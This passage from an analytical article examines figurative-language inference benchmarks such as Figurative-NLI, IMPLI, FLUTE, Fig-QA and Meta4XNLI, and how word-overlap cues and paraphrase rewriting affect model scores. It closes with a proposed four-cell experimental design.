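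The Codenames training also tests the shortcut indirectly. It rewards associating words, so it might be expected to raise MUNCH scores if association were enough to solve the task. But Qwen3-8B gained only 0.2 to 1.6 points on the three versions. Qwen3-4B gained 3.4 points on the word version and scored lower on both sentence versions, and Qwen3-1.7B's scores barely changed. With one answer per item, differences this small could be due to chance. The models may also have known the relevant associations already, so the results are only weak evidence against the shortcut.

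A brief search found no published MUNCH scores for stronger models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3, so it is unknown how well the leading models of late 2026 do on the test. The scores of small Qwen3 models are a poor guide. The test items and their answers have been on GitHub since 2024, and Tong and colleagues recommend checking whether a newer model has seen the data before evaluating it on MUNCH.

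## What inference datasets built by replacing figurative words leave behind

An inference test requires whole sentences that do or don't follow from a figurative one. Four English datasets from 2021 and 2022 create them by changing some of the words in the figurative sentence. The methods for changing the words differ, and each leaves different cues.

### Figurative-NLI and opposites

Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, turned five existing collections of simile, metaphor and irony into more than 12,500 inference pairs, now often called Figurative-NLI. Only 613 of the pairs are about metaphor. They come from 150 literal sentences, which two experts had each made metaphorical by changing the verb. For example, "The tax cut will help the economy" became "The tax cut will fertilize the economy". The metaphor is the premise and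 the literal sentence is the entailed hypothesis. To make a non-entailed hypothesis, the researchers replaced the literal verb with its opposite, which here would give something like "The tax cut will hurt the economy".

Counting shared words can't separate the two hypotheses, but because they use opposites, a model can choose between them just by classing fertilizing as good and hurting as bad. That wouldn't be enough if the false hypothesis followed the literal sense, as in "The tax cut will spread manure on the economy". Some false hypotheses are also implausible by themselves, such as "The avalanche protected anything standing in its way", so a model could reject them without the premise.

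The researchers tested three models trained on MNLI. On the metaphor pairs, where guessing scores about 50 percent, a bag-of-words model scored 54.8 percent, InferSent (a 2017 sentence encoder) 65.8 percent, and RoBERTa-large 88.1 percent. The bag-of-words score is only mildly reassuring, because a model trained on other data couldn't have learned that false hypotheses in this dataset contain opposites.

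RoBERTa's highest scores were on irony, where the hypothesis states what the ironic speaker really meant. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that most of these hypotheses used an opposite or a negation, such as "is not great" for "is great", and that this might be enough for RoBERTa to answer correctly. The label counts suggest an even simpler explanation:

| Irony collection | Non-entailed pairs | Always answering "non-entailment" | RoBERTa-large |
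|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 annotated tweets | 1,867 | 93.35% | 93.42% |
| 4,762 ironic messages | 4,762 | 100% | 94.76% |

On one collection, RoBERTa therefore scored less than a tenth of a point above what it would have got by always giving the same answer, and on the other it scored below that. These scores can't show whether the model understood any irony.

### IMPLI and nearly identical wording

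Stowe and colleagues wanted false hypotheses that were harder to reject than opposites. Their dataset, IMPLI, has 1,831 sentence pairs that annotators wrote by hand and 24,029 that a program made with the annotators' help. For most of the program's pairs, the annotators corrected dictionary definitions of 697 idioms, and the program replaced each idiom with its definition. For example, "He's stuck in bed, which is his hard cheese" entails that being stuck in bed is his bad luck.

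They made the false hypotheses in several ways. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, found some kinds much harder than others:

| How the false hypothesis arose | Premise / hypothesis | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a key word in the idiom's definition | "Alison makes the grade for Scotland" / "Alison fails for Scotland" | 78% |
| Idiom's definition put where the words are literal | "Pour in the soup" / "Pour in trouble" | 54% |
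| Invented wrong definition of the idiom | "After taking a bow, the cast met Margaret" / "After apologizing, the cast met Margaret" | 42% |
| Idiom sentence rewritten by hand | "How have you weathered the storm?" / "How have you calmed the storm?" | 35% |
| Metaphor sentence rewritten by hand | "The gun kicked back into my shoulder" / "The mule kicked back into my shoulder" | 84% |

For the invented definitions, annotators imagined they had never heard the idiom and wrote a meaning that seemed reasonable. One annotator defined "man of the cloth" as a tailor. For the handwritten sentences, they kept as much of the premise as they could.

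RoBERTa accepted 89 percent of the handwritten true paraphrases of idioms, but it also accepted 65 percent of the handwritten false ones. Mislabelled pairs can't explain errors like these. Annotators checked a sample of the program's false idiom pairs and found that 90 percent had the intended label, but RoBERTa got about half or fewer of such pairs right.

Stowe and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to RoBERTa's tendency to accept pairs with high word overlap, which is very common among the false pairs. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the metaphor pairs also keep most of their wording and RoBERTa got 84 percent of the false ones right. The researchers suggest that metaphors are easier because they are common in everyday language. A simpler possibility is that the edits often change words outside the metaphor. Changing "gun" to "mule" makes the sentence about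 something else, so a model can reject the pair without knowing what "kicked" means.

Some of the program's false sentences are also nonsense, like "Pour in trouble", and a model trained on similar pairs could use this to guess the label. RoBERTa evidently made little use of this cue. Even after the researchers added idiom pairs to its training, the smaller RoBERTa model did only slightly better than chance on false pairs with unfamiliar idioms.

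When the words of an idiom were used literally, the smaller RoBERTa did slightly better with idioms whose form varies, such as "spill the beans", than with fixed ones, though the correlation was weak (0.19). Stowe and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized one figurative meaning for each fixed idiom and applied it even where the words were literal. If so, this is the reverse of the error most metaphor tests look for, which is reading figurative words literally.

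### FLUTE and sentences from GPT-3

In *FLUTE*, Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022) object to one-word edits, which they consider too easy for language models, and to edits that don't address the metaphor's meaning. For example, the IMPLI dataset pairs "He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe" with the false hypothesis "He absorbed the beverages of his tribe". This changes what he absorbed but doesn't contradict the idea that he learned something.

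FLUTE contains 9,000 pairs covering metaphor, simile, idiom and sarcasm. Its builders had GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, write literal sentences that match or contradict a figurative one, and three experts checked and edited the results. In the metaphor, simile and idiom pairs, the literal sentence is the premise and the figurative one the hypothesis. These are the two premises for the tribe sentence, with their Jaccard overlap:

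| Premise | Label | Overlap with the metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| He mentally assimilated the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe | entailment | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| He utterly decimated his tribe's most deeply held beliefs | contradiction | 3/15 = 0.20 |

The contradiction now concerns the metaphor itself, but word overlap has become a stronger cue. A rule that labels the sentence sharing more words with the metaphor as the entailment gets this pair right by a wide margin. IMPLI's false sentence, with an overlap of 6/10, would have made the margin much smaller. Some items don't have this problem. For a hall that was "like a steam sauna", the two premises differ only in whether the hall was hot and moist or cold and dry, so their overlap is the same. An overlap baseline run on all the pairs would show which kind of item is more common.

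The figurative sentence appears once with each label, so a model that sees only that sentence can't do better than chance. Any generated phrasing that gives away the answer will be in the literal premise. GPT-3 wrote contradictions by inverting a sentence's meaning, and two of those printed in the paper contain "utterly" and "absolutely nothing". Two examples prove very little, but if GPT-3 used such emphatic words often, a model trained on the premises alone would learn to rely on them.

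The sarcasm items have a different weakness. All 2,678 sarcastic sentences contradict their premises, and the only entailments are 1,339 ordinary paraphrases, so a model that always answers "contradiction" is right two-thirds of the time. Crowd workers wrote the sarcastic sentences by making small edits to the paraphrases, such as changing "annoying" to "pleasant" in a complaint about neighbors who argue in the hallway. A model could recognize the edited sentence as sarcastic without the premise, because hardly anyone enjoys hearing neighbors argue.

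FLUTE's main precaution against shortcuts is to ask for an explanation along with the label. The researchers trained T5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write both. They scored each explanation from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a reference explanation, averaging two automatic measures of text similarity. They then counted a label as correct only if the explanation also scored high enough. For metaphor, the results were:

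| T5's training data | Label correct | Explanation also above 50 | Explanation also above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (SNLI with explanations) | 81.8% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| FLUTE | 73.3% | 55.6% | 23.7% |

Training on FLUTE improved the explanations, although fewer labels were correct. Some of the improvement may be stylistic, because GPT-3 wrote the reference explanations in both the training and the test data, and T5 could learn their phrasing. But crowd workers also preferred the new explanations, judging that 64 percent of the FLUTE-trained model's metaphor explanations fully justified the answer, compared with 36 percent of the other model's.

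A convincing explanation doesn't rule out a shortcut. A model could choose the label by word overlap and then write a sensible definition of "absorb". Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not focus on whether the explanations were faithful, meaning whether they reflected how the model reached its answer.

### Fig-QA and paired metaphors

*Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* introduced Fig-QA, which consists of pairs of sentences with opposite or very different meanings, such as "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" and "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood". Both sentences come with the same two answers, that she was committed and that she was uncommitted. Crowd workers wrote the sentences and were told to avoid metaphors common online or in books. After the researchers removed unclear and badly formed examples, 10,256 sentences remained.

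The GPT models in the study did not have to write an answer. For a metaphor *x* and two possible answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the metaphor followed by each answer:

*P*(*y*₁ | *x*) = *P*(*x*, *y*₁) / [*P*(*x*, *y*₁) + *P*(*x*, *y*₂)]

If *y*₁ was the correct answer, the model got the item right when this value was above 0.5. The researchers adjusted the probabilities for length so that longer answers were not at a disadvantage.

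These were the main scores in 2022:

| Who answered | Accuracy on single items |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, no training on Fig-QA | 53.9% |
| GPT-3 Davinci, no training on Fig-QA | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on Fig-QA | 90.3% |
| Ten human volunteers, no examples | 94.4% |

Without training on the task, the best model scored 26 points below the volunteers. RoBERTa's much smaller gap is harder to interpret because training could also have taught it how Fig-QA's writers tended to phrase things.

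Because each answer is right for one twin, a model gains nothing by preferring the answer that is more common in general. The models evidently had this preference. The researchers compared each answer's probability after the metaphor with its probability by itself. In GPT-3 without training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. Training reduced it to 0.42. In an unpaired test where the more common answer was right more often than not, the same preference would have raised GPT-3's score.

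Counting only pairs with both answers right makes this weakness much more visible. The Curie version of GPT-3 solved 17.4 percent of the pairs without training, while tossing a coin for each item would solve 25 percent and the volunteers solved 89.7 percent. Curie's figure is a little uncertain. A model that solves 17.4 percent of the pairs can get at most 58.7 percent of the paired items right, but the paper reports 65.4 percent for Curie on single items. The two figures probably come from different measurements.

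According to the paper, the twin format guards against memorized word associations. It does so for associations with the words the twins share, such as "commitment", but a model can still match the changed word with an answer. This takes little more than associating oak with strength and plywood with flimsiness. For "The girl moved as fast as a turtle", linking "turtle" with "slow" is enough. In another pair, "Money is a helpful stranger" and "Money is a murderer", the only question is whether money is good or bad, and most people would call "murderer" a negative word without reading the rest.

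Testing whether a model relies on this association alone requires an item where the association gives the wrong answer, such as "Next to the snail, the girl was a turtle", which means that the girl is fast. Fig-QA has a few items that are difficult for a similar reason, such as "the girl was as bubbly as still water". "Bubbly" suggests that she was vivacious, but the sentence means that she was bland. In the Fig-QA study, both models and people often got such sarcastic items wrong.

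They also removed the answer options for a tenth of the test set and had GPT-3 Davinci write interpretations instead. Three of the researchers judged 50.8 percent of these interpretations correct, counting restatements of the metaphor as wrong. After "His temper was a marshmallow", GPT-3 wrote that the man angered very easily and was hard to calm down. A model tested this way has no options to match against the metaphor, but its answers take much more work to score, and the three judges agreed only moderately.

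Scores have risen since 2022. In the 2025 comparison by Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, the best open model on each dataset got about 95 percent of the metaphor items right on both Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, 89 percent on Fig-QA and 88 percent on FLUTE. From IMPLI, they used only the metaphor pairs, on which RoBERTa had already done fairly well, so the results don't show whether newer models can handle the idioms that RoBERTa got wrong.

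### Metaphors that were already in the text

Metaphor identification, the task of deciding whether a word is metaphorical in its sentence, has similar problems. In *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) hid either the possibly metaphorical expression or the sentence around it, then trained models on what remained. On several datasets, these models were competitive with models given the full input. If, for instance, a dataset's metaphorical examples mostly use one set of verbs and its literal examples another, a model can predict the label from the verb alone. The researchers did not find this bias in datasets carefully sampled from natural text.

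Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Meta4XNLI*, apply the same idea to inference. They took 9,990 pairs, in English and Spanish, from two general NLI datasets called XNLI and esXNLI, and marked the metaphors already in them. They then decided whether a reader had to understand the metaphor to find the right label:

| Kind of pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Contains a metaphor that affects the label | 12.5% |
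| Contains a metaphor that doesn't affect it | 17.4% |
| Contains no metaphor | 70.2% |

In some pairs, the label depends on the figurative word. For example, a speaker says there is so much to say about a subject that they will skip it, and the hypothesis is that they want to tell everything they know about it. To see the contradiction, a reader has to know that "skip" means leaving something out. In other pairs, the figurative word doesn't affect the label. For example, a speaker advises against rummaging in a topic unless the listener wants to make sure that "we" sink, and the hypothesis is that there is a way to make them sink. "Rummage" is metaphorical, but the label depends on "sink", which appears in both sentences, so a model can label the pair correctly by matching that word.

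The main advantage of this approach is that the dataset no longer depends on one method of replacing words. Metaphors can appear in the premise, the hypothesis or both, and many are everyday expressions that a test writer would probably not have thought to include. But only the premises are natural text, taken from sources such as newspapers, fiction and telephone calls. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label, using the same procedure that left giveaway words in SNLI and MNLI. The hypotheses also contain fewer metaphors. In Spanish, 21 to 33 percent of the premises had at least one, depending on the source, compared with 10 or 11 percent of the hypotheses.

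The price is a loss of control. A pair with a relevant metaphor has no twin without one, so the researchers could only compare averages over different sentences. For the English pairs, accuracy in percent was:

| Source | XLM-RoBERTa, metaphor matters | XLM-RoBERTa, no metaphor | GPT-4o, metaphor matters | GPT-4o, no metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, development set | 86.5 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
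| XNLI, test set | 86.4 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| esXNLI | 74.3 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 81.6 |

XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual version of RoBERTa, trained here on MNLI, and GPT-4o's prompt included three examples. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri write that performance drops notably when metaphor affects the inference, but most of these gaps are too small to support that. Only GPT-4o's five-point gap on esXNLI is larger than chance would usually produce, and only barely, because it is based on 378 metaphor pairs.

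Even that gap may have little to do with metaphor. Writers composed the esXNLI pairs in Spanish, and translators produced the English version. On the original Spanish pairs, GPT-4o's gap was about one point. Annotators judged the metaphors' relevance in Spanish, and the researchers applied those judgments to the English pairs, although some metaphors had been lost in translation. In one sentence, Britney Spears's family was "disconnecting" in Malibu in Spanish but "relaxing" there in English. Some English pairs in the metaphor group may therefore contain no relevant metaphor.

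People don't always agree on which metaphors matter, either. When a second annotator independently labelled 1,000 of the Spanish pairs, agreement on which metaphors mattered was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A test builder can recover some of the control by keeping the natural premise and writing new hypotheses. If the premise says that a speaker will skip a subject, "The speaker will leave it out" would be true and "The speaker will jump over it" would be false. Both hypotheses share the same words with the premise, and the false one follows the literal sense of "skip". The builder still has to make "leave out" and "jump over" about equally similar to "skip".

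## Rewriting items to lower the overlap

A tester can also change most of an item's wording while keeping its meaning and right answer, then check whether accuracy changes. This is the opposite of a minimal pair, which changes the right answer but keeps nearly all the wording. In one Figurative-NLI pair, the premise is "The company released him after many years of service" and the hypothesis is "The company fired him after many years of service". The two sentences share eight words. If the premise becomes "His employer dismissed him when he had worked there for many years", they share only three, but the hypothesis still follows. A model that understood the first premise should accept the hypothesis again.

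Overall accuracy may not show the effect of the rewrite, though. The dataset also pairs this premise with a false hypothesis, with "hired" in place of "fired". This hypothesis also shares eight words with the original premise and three with the new one. A model that follows the overlap rule accepts both hypotheses before the rewrite and rejects both afterwards, so its accuracy is 50 percent each time, although every answer has changed. The tester therefore has to score true and false hypotheses separately. If a model follows an overlap rule, rewriting should lower its accuracy on true hypotheses and raise it on false ones.

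### Seven models and five rewritten datasets

In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri ran this experiment on Meta4XNLI and on the metaphor items of Figurative-NLI, IMPLI, FLUTE and Fig-QA. They tested seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Command R+, a language model from Cohere, wrote the literal versions. The researchers prompted it for a sentence with the same meaning and no metaphors or idioms. They also tried paraphrases by Mistral-7B but dropped them because two of the tested models scored about three points lower on them. The same two models scored only one to two points lower on average on Command R+'s paraphrases than on the original metaphors. For these models, the choice of paraphraser affected scores more than the change from metaphorical to literal wording.

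Two of the five prompts used the labels "entailment" and "other", and two used "yes" and "no". In each pair, one prompt included an example for each label and the other had no examples. The fifth described the model as an expert linguist, explained the task and gave two examples. The researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting, which normally means asking for step-by-step reasoning, but this prompt called only for "yes" or "no", and a limit of five tokens left no room for reasoning.

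The examples in this prompt are themselves unbalanced. "I am an open person" shares "I am" with the sentence it entails, "I am friendly", but "My heart is broken" shares no words with "I am happy", which it does not entail. A model could pick up an overlap rule from these examples, and Rajaee and colleagues found that a few examples can be enough to create such a bias.

The fifth prompt gave the best average scores, and Qwen2.5-72B was the strongest model. Its results before and after rewriting are below. Edit distance is the average number of letter edits between premise and hypothesis, and sentence length is the average number of tokens (roughly words).

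| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy | Edit distance | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 613 | 95.43% → 88.58% | 6.07 → 24.22 | 7.33 → 8.10 |
| IMPLI | 668 | 95.04% → 87.57% | 12.37 → 35.21 | 9.10 → 9.66 |
| FLUTE | 248 | 87.50% → 86.69% | 23.60 → 37.20 | 8.74 → 9.93 |
| Fig-QA | 2,188 | 85.24% → 80.57% | 27.31 → 36.32 | 7.00 → 7.58 |
| Meta4XNLI | 598 | 90.47% → 88.63% | 101.44 → 108.42 | 16.02 → 16.73 |

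Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphorical content does. There is a good case for this. All seven models did worse on the rewritten versions of Figurative-NLI, IMPLI and Meta4XNLI, and the three largest did worse in 14 of their 15 comparisons. If the metaphors had made these items hard, plain wording should have helped. Rewriting also made the premise and hypothesis less alike, and Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell most on the two datasets where edit distance rose most. Those two datasets also had the most similar sentences and the highest scores to begin with. On this view, models do well on metaphor tests largely because the premise and hypothesis are nearly identical.

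The researchers attribute whatever ability remains to learning from the examples in the prompt and to "linguistic knowledge". The second explanation makes the conclusion hard to refute, because a metaphor test is supposed to measure linguistic knowledge such as knowing that "released" can mean "fired".

### Whether edit distance explains the scores

Longer sentences tend to have larger edit distances however similar they are, and the paper doesn't adjust for this. A rough correction is to divide the average distance by the average sentence length. For the original Figurative-NLI items that gives 6.07 / 7.33 = 0.83 edits per token, and for Meta4XNLI 101.44 / 16.02 = 6.33. The full set of corrected figures is a new calculation from the published averages:

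| Dataset | Edits per token, original | Edits per token, rewritten | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 0.83 | 2.99 | −6.85 |
| IMPLI | 1.36 | 3.64 | −7.47 |
| FLUTE | 2.70 | 3.75 | −0.81 |
| Fig-QA | 3.90 | 4.79 | −4.67 |
| Meta4XNLI | 6.33 | 6.48 | −1.84 |

The correction leaves the datasets in the same order, but Meta4XNLI's distance is now 1.6 times Fig-QA's rather than 3.7 times. Even the smaller ratio probably overstates the difference, because Meta4XNLI's premises are about twice as long as its hypotheses, and turning a long sentence into a short one takes many deletions even if every word of the short one comes from the long one. Dividing each pair's distance by the number of letters in its longer sentence would be better, but that requires the individual items.

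For four of the datasets, the corrected figures strengthen the researchers' case. Across their original and rewritten versions, accuracy falls almost steadily as edits per token increase, from 95.43 percent at 0.83 edits to 80.57 percent at 4.79. Meta4XNLI is an exception, because it has the least overlap by either measure but Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA.

Meta4XNLI's labels may be part of the reason. Only about a third of its pairs with a relevant metaphor are entailments. If the tested pairs have the same mix, always answering "non-entailment" would score about 66 percent, compared with 50 percent on FLUTE and Fig-QA. Qwen2.5-72B closed 72 percent of the gap between each dataset's baseline and a perfect score on Meta4XNLI, 75 percent on FLUTE and 70 percent on Fig-QA. By this measure, Meta4XNLI isn't unusually easy, but it is no harder than Fig-QA despite having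 less overlap.

Five datasets are too few to settle the matter. Across the original versions, the rank correlation between edit distance and accuracy is −0.70, but randomly shuffling the scores would produce a correlation at least that negative 12 percent of the time. The datasets also differ in their sources, their labels and the novelty of their metaphors. The case for sentence length is even weaker, because Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest score.

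A more basic problem with explaining high scores by high overlap is that an overlap rule would score only about 50 percent on Figurative-NLI, not 95. Nearly identical wording can, however, make the task easier. With eight of nine words matching, a model only has to compare "released" with "fired" or "hired", and the similarity of single words may be enough for that. This is a more plausible version of the researchers' claim, but edit distance can't test it, because it measures spelling rather than meaning.

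The smaller models also provide evidence that metaphor matters. These are the scores with the fifth prompt, in percent, before and after rewriting:

| Model | Average of five datasets | Fig-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.2 → 79.8 | 70.9 → 78.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.9 → 79.7 | 76.4 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4 → 83.7 | 74.9 → 76.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.5 → 79.6 | 76.2 → 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.4 → 85.3 | 81.6 → 79.8 |
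| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9 → 86.3 | 89.5 → 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.7 → 86.4 | 85.2 → 80.6 |

On Fig-QA, the four small models improved by between 1.5 and 7.3 points even though the rewritten premises were less similar to the hypotheses, probably because Command R+ had already interpreted the metaphors for them. Fig-QA's writers avoided common metaphors, so small models would benefit most from such help on these items. If surface features mattered more than metaphor for every model, the small models should have lost accuracy on Fig-QA too.

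The averages in this table are recalculated because the published ones for the Qwen and Gemma models don't match the individual scores. They match only if the average before rewriting leaves out Fig-QA and the average after rewriting leaves out Meta4XNLI. Those omissions make Qwen2.5-72B's average appear to fall by 6.3 points instead of 4.3. Qwen2.5-7B's average is also slightly uncertain, because its published score on rewritten FLUTE, 84.18 percent, doesn't correspond to any whole number of right answers out of 248.

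Results on natural text suggest that metaphor has some effect on the largest Qwen model too. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri compared English pairs from Meta4XNLI and found that Qwen2.5-72B, given the longer of two prompts, scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower on pairs with a relevant metaphor than on pairs with none, depending on the source. The model lost a similar amount, 1.8 points, when Command R+ rewrote the Meta4XNLI metaphors. The first comparison uses different sentences and the second uses imperfect paraphrases, so neither supports a firm ranking of the two effects.

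### How rewriting goes wrong

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri read through items that Qwen2.5-72B had answered correctly in their original form but incorrectly after rewriting. Some paraphrases still contained a metaphor, some changed which label was correct, and some lowered the overlap as intended.

The clearest case of a rewrite changing the correct label is in Meta4XNLI. The original premise describes a woman as Chanel's muse for seven years, which entails the hypothesis that she was Chanel's muse. Command R+ changed the premise to say that she had worked for the company as a model. Working as a model doesn't entail being a muse, so the correct label became "non-entailment". Qwen2.5-72B gave that answer but was marked wrong because the researchers had kept the original label.

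The other printed examples are harder to classify. Command R+ turned "Her mind is a steel trap" into "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory". The researchers count this as a paraphrase that kept a metaphor, because of "sharp". But the hypothesis is that she remembers everything, no matter how insignificant. An excellent memory doesn't guarantee that, so the label has arguably changed here too.

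In one IMPLI item, the premise "And they felt it rising, rising" was rewritten as "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height". Qwen2.5-72B rejected the false hypothesis "And they felt the carpet rising, rising" before the rewrite and accepted it afterward. The researchers attribute the change to lower overlap, but a model that relied on word overlap should be less likely to accept the hypothesis when overlap falls. A printed FLUTE error also runs against that rule. The IMPLI paraphrase may be bad. If "rising" was the metaphor, "increasing in height" paraphrases its literal sense, and a rising carpet fits the new premise better than the original.

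The paper doesn't report how many errors belong to each kind, or how the changes divide between true and false hypotheses. It does report how many answers went from right to wrong. Together with the accuracies, these counts also show how many went from wrong to right:

| Dataset | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of changed labels that would explain the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 57 | 15 | 7.5% |
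| IMPLI | 77 | 27 | 8.3% |
| Fig-QA | 193 | 91 | 6.6% |
| FLUTE | 13 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Meta4XNLI | 35 | 24 | 2.3% |

The drops on FLUTE (13 losses, 11 gains) and Meta4XNLI (35 losses, 24 gains) could be due to chance, since losses and gains are nearly even. On the other three datasets, losses clearly outnumber gains.

The last column estimates how many bad paraphrases it would take to produce each fall by themselves. Let *a* be the accuracy before rewriting, and suppose the model answers the rewritten pairs just as accurately. If a share *s* of the paraphrases changed the right label but the scorer used the old one, then

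measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*s*

and the apparent fall is *s*(2*a* − 1). On Figurative-NLI, *a* is 0.9543, so a fall of 0.0685 requires *s* = 0.0685 / 0.9086, or 7.5 percent. That is about 46 of the 613 paraphrases.

Error rates like these are realistic. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword factual and mathematical questions, then discarded any rewording that failed either of two automatic checks of its meaning. When people judged about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions, agreement was between 92 and 98 percent, depending on the dataset. So up to 8 percent were in doubt even after checking. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri did no such checking, but they recommend manual inspection for future work.

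Bad paraphrases probably don't explain the whole drop, however. Rewriting lowered Gemma-3-27B's score on IMPLI by 23 points with the barest prompt and by 5 with the fifth. The paraphrases were the same both times, so label changes can hardly explain the extra 18 points. Some of that difference may come from answers that contained neither permitted label, which the researchers counted as errors, but the model may well have been more sensitive to wording when it had no examples.

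Rewording can also lower scores when no metaphor is involved. Across 13 models, Faghih and colleagues found that average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but for some models and datasets the verdict changed on as many as 23 percent of the questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 94.0 to 89.7 percent when averaged over the different wordings. Rewording barely affects some other models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured the largest drop caused by any of several kinds of paraphrase, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The drop was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B's average fall of 4.3 points on the metaphor datasets is within that range, so the ordinary effect of rewording could explain part of it.

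Unfamiliar phrasing may be one source of that loss. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice answers by the probability a model assigned to their exact words. Replacing only the right answer with its most probable paraphrase raised a small model's accuracy on easy science questions by about 8 points. The models gave higher probability to plain, standard phrases, such as "speed of movement" over "the rate of the motion". A conventional metaphor is often the standard phrase, unlike a rewording such as "experienced the sensation of something increasing in height".

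A before-and-after comparison therefore combines several effects. Literal wording may raise a model's score if the metaphor was hard for it, while lower overlap, awkward phrasing, leftover metaphors and changed labels may each lower the score. The net change doesn't show how large any one effect is.

### Crossing overlap with figurative wording

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri changed two things at once, going from figurative sentences with high overlap to literal ones with lower overlap. But literal wording doesn't have to lower overlap. If "released" in the first example became "dismissed" and nothing else changed, the premise would be literal and would still share eight words with the hypothesis. A cleaner experiment includes all four combinations:

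| Premise | High-overlap hypotheses | Low-overlap hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative: "Reporters flooded the courtroom on Monday" | True: "Reporters filled the courtroom on Monday" / False: "Reporters soaked the courtroom on Monday" | True: "Many journalists came to court" / False: "Many journalists spilled water in court" |
| Literal: "Reporters crowded the courtroom on Monday" | The same two | The same two |

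Each high-overlap hypothesis shares five of seven distinct words with either premise, a Jaccard overlap of 0.71, and the low-overlap hypotheses share none. Moving from one row to the other therefore changes the wording from figurative to literal without changing the overlap, and moving between columns changes the overlap without changing whether the wording is figurative or literal. Within each cell, the true and false hypotheses have equal overlap, and the false ones are based on the literal sense of "flooded".

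Let FH and FL be the accuracy on figurative premises with high and low overlap, and LH and LL the accuracy on literal ones. Then

overlap effect = [(FH − FL) + (LH − LL)] / 2

metaphor effect = [(LH − FH) + (LL − FL)] / 2

The first is the average loss from lower overlap, and the second is the average loss from figurative wording. The percentages below are invented, to show how to read the results:

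| Invented model | FH | FL | LH | LL | Overlap effect | Metaphor effect | Simple change, FH to LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 94 | 76 | 19 | 5 | −14 |
| B | 78 | 75 | 94 | 92 | 2.5 | 16.5 | +14 |
| C | 93 | 68 | 94 | 92 | 13.5 | 12.5 | −1 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's conclusion fits model A, which loses 19 points when overlap is lower but only 5 when the item contains a metaphor. Model B has trouble with metaphor however the hypothesis is worded, so rewriting the metaphor literally helps it, as it helped the small models on Fig-QA.

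Model C handles literal sentences at either level of overlap, and metaphors when the wording is close, but it fails on metaphors with new wording, as one would expect of a model that gets metaphor items right by matching words. The two averages, 13.5 and 12.5, don't show this failure. In the simple before-and-after comparison, model C loses only one point and looks almost perfectly robust, so a tester should always report all four cells.

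People have to check the labels. Faghih and colleagues' automatic filter usefully discards rewordings that share 80 percent or more of their words with the original, but it also uses an older NLI model to test whether the two sentences entail each other. Such a model might reject good low-overlap paraphrases, and it might misclassify the metaphors the test is about. The remaining items would then be the ones that are already easy for a model.

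*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) has good instructions for human checkers. Native speakers judge separately whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning and whether it sounds natural. Errors of meaning include a flipped negation, a different number, a reversed comparison, and any addition, omission or weakening that alters the claim. Differences in wording or style do not count. Checkers also correct failed paraphrases and mark them as corrected, so the test keeps its difficult items.

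In an inference test, even a fair paraphrase can change whether the hypothesis follows, as "She has an excellent memory" does when it replaces the steel trap. Someone who hasn't seen the original label should therefore label each new premise-hypothesis pair.

It also helps to check whether bigger rewrites contain more errors of meaning, because if they do in a metaphor test, the overlap effect will partly measure bad paraphrasing. *SPENCE* (2026), a study of questions put to databases, checked this on a small scale. It gave annotators 300 paraphrases whose structure differed from the original by varying amounts, without telling them how much each one differed. Errors of meaning were no more common in the paraphrases that differed more.

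The figurative and literal premises should be as alike as possible in other ways, which psychologists have found difficult to achieve. *Selective Metaphor Impairments After Left, Not Right, Hemisphere Injury* used 60 pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences matched for length, familiarity, word frequency, concreteness and other properties, but people still found the metaphors less natural and harder to picture. In *Difficulty and pleasure in the comprehension of verb-based metaphor sentences*, the median cosine between verb and noun was 0.17 in literal sentences and 0.11 in familiar metaphors, so literal premises may be easier partly because their words go together more often. The same applies to the verbs in the hypotheses, since "crowded" is probably closer to "filled" than "flooded" is. A tester can measure these similarities and compare the rows again using only items where they are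 about equal.

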